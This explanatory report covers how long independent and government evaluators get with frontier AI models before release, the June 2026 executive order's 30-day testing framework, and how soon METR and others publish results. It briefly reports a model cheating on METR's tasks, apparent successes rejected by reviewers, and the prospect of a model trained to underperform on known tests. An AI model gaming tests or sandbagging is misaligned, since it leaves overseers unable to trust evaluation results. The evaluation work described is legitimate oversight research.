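Researchers also told Axios that they often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. These limits can restrict testing as much as a shortage of days. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for each attempt. If every attempt used its full allowance, one pass through the tasks would take about 5.4 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of a million tokens a minute, that pass would run continuously for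 nearly four days. Four testers sharing the limit equally would each need 15 days. Real runs use far fewer tokens because many tasks are short, but testers also have to repeat the tasks.

Google and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that their outside testers had higher limits than ordinary customers, but still had explicit caps. Brundage and colleagues list other ways testers lose time. Some software faults appear only after hours of running a benchmark, very large and slow models can cause the system to time out, and a developer may update the model halfway through and make the earlier results useless. Losing a day is more serious in a one-week window, where it is a fifth of the working time, than in a three-week one.

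### Whether the windows are shrinking

The steepest version of the trend, from seven months for GPT-4 to six days for o1-preview, measures GPT-4 from the start of tester recruitment and o1-preview by one organisation's access. Without the recruitment figure, the case for a large fall after 2023 rests on the Financial Times's sources and GPT-4o's ten-week programme. Both suggest a fall, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that access had "only rarely" come more than a few weeks before launch. Access time therefore probably fell between 2023 and late 2024, but the size of the fall is unknown because nobody has published how long any single tester had with GPT-4.

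METR's work on OpenAI's models is the best guide to the period since then, because the tester and the developer stay the same. METR had six days with o1-preview and 12 with o1-mini in September 2024, then seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It spent 15 days to three weeks on o3 that spring and three weeks on GPT-5 in the summer, then two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. METR's testing periods were getting longer when the Financial Times published its report about shrinking tests.

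Anthropic's testing periods have been shorter and have changed less over time. Outside testers had, or spent, about a week on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and at most about a week on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had at most 12 days to test Claude Opus 4.6, so that period may have been longer than the previous one or about the same.

#### Smaller steps between models

A model that differs little from its predecessor should need less testing. METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an incremental improvement on GPT-5 and built on its analysis of that model. The new model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, only slightly longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. METR also estimated that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It did not consider even 20 hours enough for the catastrophic risks it was studying, so it had less reason to examine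 each small improvement in depth.

The explanation fits OpenAI's 2025 models fairly well. METR had one week with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not consider a frontier model, and about three with GPT-5. But o1-preview is a strong counterexample. It was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model called for more testing time, but METR had o1-preview for only six days. METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, but could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities.

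Claude Opus 4.6 also fits poorly with the idea that models that are harder to assess get longer outside testing. Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out its next danger thresholds with confidence. It had planned on its tests being able to do this, but the model had outgrown many of them. Apollo still had only 12 days to test it.

#### More frequent releases

Developers now release models so often that six months of testing for each would be impractical. Since early 2024, the median top-ranked model has held first place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. A model delayed six months for testing could be well behind its competitors when it came out.

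Frequent releases also spread the testing over more models. METR's four disclosed evaluations of OpenAI models in 2025 add up to 53 to 63 days, depending on whether one counts 15 days or three weeks for o3 and ten days or two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That is still well below six months, but much closer to it than the time for any one model. If successive models are similar, what METR learned about one helped it evaluate the next, and looking only at the time per model exaggerates how much testing was lost.

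This is a reason for shorter windows, but it isn't evidence against them. The Financial Times's sources blamed competition for the shorter tests, and competition also drives the faster releases. Accumulated knowledge also doesn't help much when the old tests no longer work on a new model, as happened to Apollo.

#### Selective disclosure

Developers and testers decide which windows to publish, so those in the table may not be typical. A contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes the terms of the agreement confidential, which could include the length of access. OpenAI has allowed METR to publish detailed dates, so the rules don't prevent disclosure, but they leave the decision largely to OpenAI. The article describes several forms of outside testing but gives no standard length of access.

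The bias could go in either direction. Developers have a reason to advertise long windows, while testers have a reason to mention short ones because readers need to know how thorough the work was. METR, for example, wrote that it had "only" three weeks for o3.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked several companies for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before deployment. OpenAI reported more than two weeks and up to three for GPT-5, which roughly agrees with METR's account. Google DeepMind reported more than three weeks and up to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. The institute's comparison has no information about outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

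These answers suggest that windows at Google and xAI may be longer than the public record implies, but they give maximums, which are a poor guide to a company's usual window. OpenAI reported the shortest maximum of the three, and outsiders can check only its answer, because Google and xAI did not name their testers. Google's answers about access also refer to the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public had been using an earlier version since 25 March, so some of the "pre-deployment" testing may have happened after the model's first release.

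Selective disclosure matters most for 2026, when the complaints to Axios appeared. The table gives lengths for only two private windows from that year, Apollo's and SecureBio's, and neither shows a fall from an earlier figure for the same tester. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol could have extended the longest comparable series into the summer of 2026, but it lists what access METR received and not when that access began or how long it lasted. METR had published a day-by-day log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

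## Government testing before and after release

In the few cases where the length is public, government institutes had about a week to test a new model before its release. They can test Chinese models only after release, and their reports on those models have mostly come about a month after it. Under an executive order of June 2026, American agencies can have up to 30 days with the models that are best at hacking. But the tests are classified and the administration has kept the detailed rules secret, so the public doesn't know how much of that time the agencies get.

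### Access before release

The US and UK government institutes that test frontier models depend on developers' consent. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department turned into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2024, the US institute and the UK AI Safety Institute ran their first joint pre-release tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They published their findings after the models were released, the Claude report on 19 November (28 days after release) and the o1 report on 18 December (13 days after release).

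In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

The clearest figures for how long governments had access are for Anthropic's models. UK AISI got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. Two months later, UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and CAISI had one week. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the disclosed periods of government access are three working days, for UK AISI's alignment tests, and one week.

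The drop from eight days to three working days is smaller than it looks. UK AISI's seven days with Sonnet 4.5 ran from a Monday to a Monday and included only five working days. The figure for Opus 4.6 may also cover only the time spent on one set of tests, not the whole period of access. Three models from one company are too few to tell a trend from a difference in counting.

Governments got no more testing time than private testers, who had up to 12 days with Claude Opus 4.6 and, in 2025, two or three weeks with some of OpenAI's models.

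### Reports after release

For Chinese models, the publication lag includes all the work from setting up the tests to clearing the report. The table gives these lags where they can be calculated, along with those for UK AISI's newest report on American models.

| Model | Release | Institute | Report | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | CAISI | 30 Sep 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug 2025 | CAISI | 30 Sep 2025 | About 40 |
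| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | CAISI | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | CAISI | 17 Jul 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | Both, jointly | 23 Jul 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | UK AISI | 1 Dec 2026 | 89 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | UK AISI | 1 Dec 2026 | 14 |

CAISI put three DeepSeek models in one report, so the 40-day delay for V3.1, the newest and best of them, is a fairer measure of how fast CAISI worked than the 253 days for R1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, describes a large evaluation comparing seven models on 19 benchmarks in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared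 with 8% for the American models.

Part of the lag for Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was unavoidable. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published on December 12, includes the number of downloads in the model's first month, which was only a tenth of R1's. CAISI couldn't have had that figure before early December, but it could have published the capability results sooner. Those results showed that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but less capable than the leading American ones.

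CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the only case in the table with separate dates for testing and publication. CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July and NIST (2026) published it nine days later, so almost 30% of the 31-day lag came after the work was done. CAISI found the model potentially harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It added that people who run such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

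CAISI seems to have moved faster with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested the model in April 2026 and published its evaluation on 1 May, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), so testing, writing and clearance together took a month at most. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. But it found the model more cost-efficient than a small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

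#### The joint test of Kimi K3

The quickest report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was also the narrowest, covering only hacking. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, according to a trade press article, Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking.

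For an open-weight model, the download date matters more than the initial release date, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model while it runs only on the developer's computers, but nobody can do so after people have downloaded it. The evaluation came four days before the planned download date, a lag of −4 days. Moonshot had little time to act on the findings and went ahead with the release.

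In a July report on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI said it was delaying its fuller test of Kimi K3 until the model could be downloaded, so that it could test all three on the same basis. The download was still to come when the report was published, which dates the report to the second half of July, 30 to 45 days after GLM-5.2's release. CAISI, working separately, took a similar time, 31 days, to report on the same model.

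The lag for CAISI's broader reports fell from about 40 days to 36 and then 31. Three reports are too few to establish that CAISI has sped up, particularly as the first compared seven models.

#### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on 1 December 2026, two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. By then, OpenAI had already released a successor to GPT-6 Astra. In the tests, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

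Neither figure shows when UK AISI did the work. It may have tested GPT-6 Astra in September and waited for the newer model to report both together, or it may have begun much later. The company and the British government could also have known the results long before the public did.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that could give the American government far more than a week. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The framework has four steps:

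1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and others from the defence department.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
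4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose the government gets a model on 1 March, partners get it on 31 March and the public gets it on 14 April. The government's 30 days end on 31 March, but if it can keep using the model while the partners do, it has 44 days of access before the public release.

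Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework. A full 30 days would include at least 20 weekdays, which is enough to meet the European code's figure for most evaluations and several times what UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons but ordinary at hacking would not be covered. The order gives the final decision on coverage to an intelligence agency, which it does not require to publish anything. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI by name.

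#### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, rather than the final 30. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, gives this account and adds that some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

The only other notable change BGR found routes NIST's part in the process through the Secretary of Commerce. BGR managing director Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, because the government still sets the threshold and helps decide who gets early access.

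#### How voluntary it is

The order says this section cannot be used to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and companies face no penalty for staying out. But the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stays out may be less likely to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. They advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules.

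Events that summer suggest the pressure was real. On 25 June, before the framework existed, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to initially offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI made the model generally available two weeks later, on 9 July.

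CNBC later reported that the government had taken over from the companies in deciding who got early access to frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises CNBC's report, which relied on two unnamed people. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true if companies are formally free to refuse but expect negative consequences if they do.

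### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on time. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it consisted of voluntary cybersecurity tests, as the order had specified.

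On 4 August, officials told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish the White House framework for testing AI models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that this raised concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret, and there is no sign that the administration has published it since.

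There are good reasons to keep the exact hacking tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might find them useful. But these reasons don't explain why the procedure has to be secret too. The administration could disclose how many days testing normally takes, or how many models it has tested, without revealing the tasks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. It admits that an extra assessor would need time and money, but considers this manageable because these centres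 already have secure facilities and government contracts. If the 30-day limit stayed in place, however, a second check would leave fewer days for the first.

### Washington's request to test before Britain

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

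METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It ran a small number of tests in that time and otherwise relied mainly on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). A lack of time before the launch therefore probably doesn't explain why UK AISI was left out.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same system with different safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions on biology and hacking, to vetted users. In principle, UK AISI could test Fable 5.1 from release day like any other customer, but the model's safeguards would block some of the requests that a government tester most needs to make.

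On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the story to Politico and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. The report is well supported for a story based on unnamed officials, because it has a source in each government.

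An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The earlier access periods seem inconsistent with this. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and CAISI had a week, so if both had the model until release, UK AISI started first. The policy may have applied only to the most recent models, or the US government may not have enforced it before. In July the two institutes had also tested Kimi K3 together, though that was a Chinese model already publicly available.

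There is a reasonable case for the American position. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government may want to repair its own systems before anyone else gets access. But a British government institute is an unlikely attacker, and the delay can leave it less time to test. If a developer allows ten days for all government testing and the Americans use eight, UK AISI has two left. It could keep its usual week only if the developer started the testing earlier or postponed the release.

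Britain's Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries the Reuters summary, in which neither the administration nor the two companies had yet responded to questions, so the Telegraph was the only source for the reversal at that point.

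UK AISI had probably regained early access to Anthropic's models within a month of the Telegraph's report. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which UK AISI published in December 2026, covers its testing of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic announced on 9 November. Whether UK AISI had as many days for testing as before is not public.

### Tests without a public record

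If a government classifies a test or never publishes it, outsiders cannot tell whether it took place. The NSA may have examined every major American model since August 2026, or only one or two. The order allows it to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might mention one in a system card, but the order does not require the company to do so.

A secret test leaves a more serious gap than a late report because outsiders don't know whether a result is pending, and the report may never come. The lags in the table cover only the tests that a government decided to publish.

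CAISI publishes mostly about Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of them, and all the recent model evaluations on NIST's list of CAISI's output are of Chinese models. This is weak evidence about how much CAISI tests American models, because its agreements with American developers allow it to test those models privately.

It is unclear whether CAISI is still publishing. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that it had stopped releasing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. The story (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) uses the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. The entries are undated, so CAISI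 may have resumed publishing after the story appeared. Or the story may have overstated the halt, which may have applied mainly to research on American models.

Government tests can be useful even when the results are secret, because a government can warn a developer privately and the developer can fix a flaw without telling anyone. These uses depend on the access window rather than the publication lag.

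A shortage of staff and money could also explain some of the silence. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 it hired a director who lasted only days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been running it temporarily since then.

The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office asked developers to keep their models from UK AISI. Some critics told the Associated Press that political pressure could lead the centre to soften or withhold its findings, while others thought being closer to the president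 might bring it more money.

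## How soon independent test results appear after release

METR has published its main measurement of a new model as early as release day and as late as 77 days afterwards, and for some models it never published one. The release-day results were for models it had tested beforehand. METR's delays grew after late 2025, but the sample is small, and much of the change is because METR got fewer of the newer models before release. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, ranked a new OpenAI model within a day of its release in November 2026.

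### METR's dated log

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a web page that lists each model's time horizon and logs when METR added the model. The log runs from March 2025 to May 2026. The table compares the log's dates with the models' release dates.

| Model | Release | Time horizon published | Lag in days | Disclosed early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 6 Mar 2025 | 45 | No |
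| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 4 Apr 2025 | 39 | Yes |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 20 Jul 2025 | 11 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 1 | No |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 1 | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 13 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | 77 | No |
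| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 25 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 36 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 (limited preview) | 8 May 2026 | 31 | No |

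GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears in the log twice, on 19 November 2025 and 3 February 2026. The second entry is probably there because METR moved to a larger set of tasks in late January. Using the second date by mistake would give a lag of 76 days instead of zero. The table leaves out o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b, which are smaller models, and an entry for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen that doesn't identify the versions.

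The log isn't perfectly reliable. It dates the GPT-5 result to 6 August, a day before the model's release, but METR dates its full report to 7 August, so the table uses that date. METR launched the log's page only on 6 February 2026, so it must have added the older entries retrospectively. The log also has no entry for Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, although METR gives time horizons for both (86 and 75 minutes) in its announcement of the new tasks.

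The new tasks may also explain the longest lag. When METR announced them on 29 January, Gemini 3 Pro had been out for 72 days and GPT-5.2 for 49. Results for both followed within a week. If METR waited so that it could test these models on the new tasks, their lags are weak evidence of how quickly it can evaluate a model.

Early results may need correcting. Fifteen days after Claude Opus 4.6 was released, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. METR then found a mistake in its statistical model and corrected its figures on 3 March, 26 days after the release, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The current estimate is about 12 hours.

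### Why some models have no result

METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity, so it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, and it sometimes picks a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It publishes a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. The page names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon.

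By spring 2026, METR also had trouble measuring the strongest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged task set "nearly saturated". In May, METR published an estimate of about 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and, on the same day, added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. More staff could have shortened the queue, but METR needed new tasks to measure stronger models reliably.

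METR published its test results for GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's general release, but said that none of its time horizon figures was a robust measurement. It found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A publication lag can therefore be calculated for the report, but not for a robust time horizon.

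METR added no entries to the log between 8 May and at least 6 October, when Metavert checked it. On 20 November it published a large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update found recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The update appeared 78 days after GPT-6 Astra's release.

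METR was still evaluating models and publishing results during those months, but these results do not appear in its time-horizon log. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had access through Anthropic's API for 10 business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research. It published a summary on 22 September (METR, 2026).

These newer reports also have a delay between observation and publication. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic announced the model, so the publication lag is zero. But the observations in it date from 23 September, when METR judged the model to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The public learned this 47 days later. By then METR had completed a broader assessment of Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to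 that assessment for its current view.

### Counting the models that are still waiting

The median lag for the 16 generally released models in the table is 15 days. It excludes the three models that METR named as unmeasured. As of 6 October, all three had gone about five months or more without a result, far longer than the lag for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is a way to include such censored observations. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Here, "survival" means that a model still has no result. On each day when a result appears, one takes the number of models still waiting just before it (n) and the number that get a result that day (d). The share that goes on waiting is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares together gives the proportion of all models that would still be waiting after that day:

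S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every result up to day t

With the three unmeasured models included, the calculation starts with 19.

| Day | Waiting just before | Results | Share that goes on waiting | Still without a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 19 | 5 | 14/19 | 74% |
| 11 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 68% |
| 13 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 63% |
| 15 | 12 | 2 | 10/12 | 53% |
| 25 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 47% |

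The median is the first day on which the last column reaches 50% or less, so it rises from 15 days to 25.

Here, putting the three models at the end of the list and counting to the middle would give the same answer. The method is more useful when some of the unmeasured models are new. On 6 October, GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for 89 days without a usable time horizon, Claude Opus 5 for 74, Claude Fable 5.1 for 35 and GPT-6 Astra for 33. Adding these four makes 23 models, of which 13 (57%) still had no usable time horizon after day 25.

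The next result comes on day 36. On 6 October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than 36 days, so it wasn't yet known whether they would have a result by day 36. They count as waiting up to days 33 and 35 and then leave the calculation. One of the 11 remaining models gets its result on day 36, so the proportion still waiting falls to 57% × 10/11, or 51%. On day 39 it falls below half, to 46%, so the median is 39 days.

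The same log gives a median of 15, 25 or 39 days, depending on which unmeasured models are included. Even 39 days is probably too low. The method assumes that models that leave the calculation early are as likely to be measured later as those that stay in it. That was false by autumn 2026, because METR's old tasks could no longer measure the strongest models. The four added models are also only some of the frontier models released after May.

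### Whether METR is getting slower

The median lag is one day for the seven models in the table that came out between January and September 2025, and 25 days for the nine that reached general release between November 2025 and March 2026. METR had pre-release access to a much larger share of the first group, which may explain some of the difference.

METR had documented early access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It very probably also had early access to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it published results for each one day after its release and says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The next table separates these six models from the rest.

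| Median lag | Jan–Sep 2025 | Nov 2025–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1 day (7 models) | 25 days (9 models) |
| Documented or probable early access | 1 day (5 models) | 0 days (1 model) |
| Other models | 28 days (2 models) | About 30 days (8 models) |

Among models that METR apparently had to wait for, the lag hardly changed. A median of only two models, with lags as far apart as 11 and 45 days, is unreliable, so METR could have become somewhat faster or slower without the median showing it. But most of the jump from one day to 25 comes from a change in the mix of models.

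Results can take weeks to appear even when evaluators have early access. METR spent about a week evaluating Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its estimate of the model's time horizon appeared 39 days after release.

Another way to look for a trend is to compare the models in pairs. Among the 16 measured models, the later release had the longer lag in 70 pairs and the shorter in 44, with six ties. If lag were unrelated to release order, a difference at least this large between the two counts would occur by chance about one time in four, so this is weak evidence of a trend toward longer lags.

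Including the three unmeasured models changes the result. They were among the last released and had already gone longer without a result than any of the others, so the count becomes 118 pairs to 44. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in a hundred if the lags were independent. They are not, because METR tends to publish results in batches, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Still, it is fair to say that time horizons became slower to appear, or stopped appearing, for models released from late 2025 on. The evidence comes largely from the three missing results, which have at least two possible causes, METR's limited capacity and its saturated tasks.

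The change is clearest for OpenAI. METR published on release day for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then took 55, 15 and 36 days for the next three models in the table and had published nothing for GPT-5.5. For Google's two models, the delay fell from 77 days to 55. A general slowdown at METR would not explain both trends well. METR and OpenAI may have stopped arranging early tests for every release, or METR may have used its early access for other work, as it later did with Anthropic's models.

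None of this can show whether independent evaluation in general is slowing down. The log covers one organisation and one kind of test.

### Why other benchmarks are faster

By 18 November 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and one day after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Epoch AI had placed both models at the top of its index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and found that none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

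Ordinary benchmarks are quick to run because each question is short, a program can mark the answers, and the questions don't depend on each other. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model needs two minutes for each, an operator that runs 100 at a time will have the results in 20 minutes. If the operator already has the software set up and the developer opens access on release day, it can publish a score the same afternoon.

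A long task for an AI agent can't be split up in this way, because each step depends on the previous one. Even so, METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take only about a day. Repairs, repeated runs and human checks for cheating stretch this to at least one or two weeks. The fastest results for models without disclosed or probable early access took 11, 13, 15 and 15 days, which is about as quick as that process allows. For Gemini 3 Pro, at least two months of the 77 days must have been spent on something other than a normal evaluation.

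METR could publish faster by leaving out the human checks, but this might inflate its estimates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, accepting every apparent success would have produced a time horizon of more than 270 hours, about 24 times the estimate that counts cheating as failure. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which Metavert summarises, found the same problem on a smaller scale. Reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

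METR's newest tasks need even more human judgment. In one, according to Faisal, models design an AI evaluation and METR's staff decide whether they could use it in their own research. Staff have to read and assess each proposal, so extra computing power won't speed up the marking much. METR may learn more from tasks like this about whether AI can do research, but the results will take longer.

Tests that go beyond ordinary quiz questions can also produce results quickly. Epoch AI had results for GPT-6.2 Astra on its work tasks within a day of release. It may have had the model before release, which would fit the pattern in METR's log, where preparation and early access affect the delay at least as much as task length does.

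Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page takes its figures directly from METR, so it and METR's own page count as one source for anyone comparing operators.

### How much of the lead was over

Whether 15 or 50 days is a long wait depends partly on how soon a better model is released. The table below uses METR's results to show how long each leading model stayed ahead. A model's lead starts on its release day and ends when a model with a longer time horizon is released. The ranking uses results from METR's older task set for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 and METR's current figures for later models. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because METR seems to have measured it only on the newer tasks.

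| Model | Days in the lead | Lag in days | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 39 | 76% |
| o3 | 84 | 0 | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 104 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 25 | 147% |
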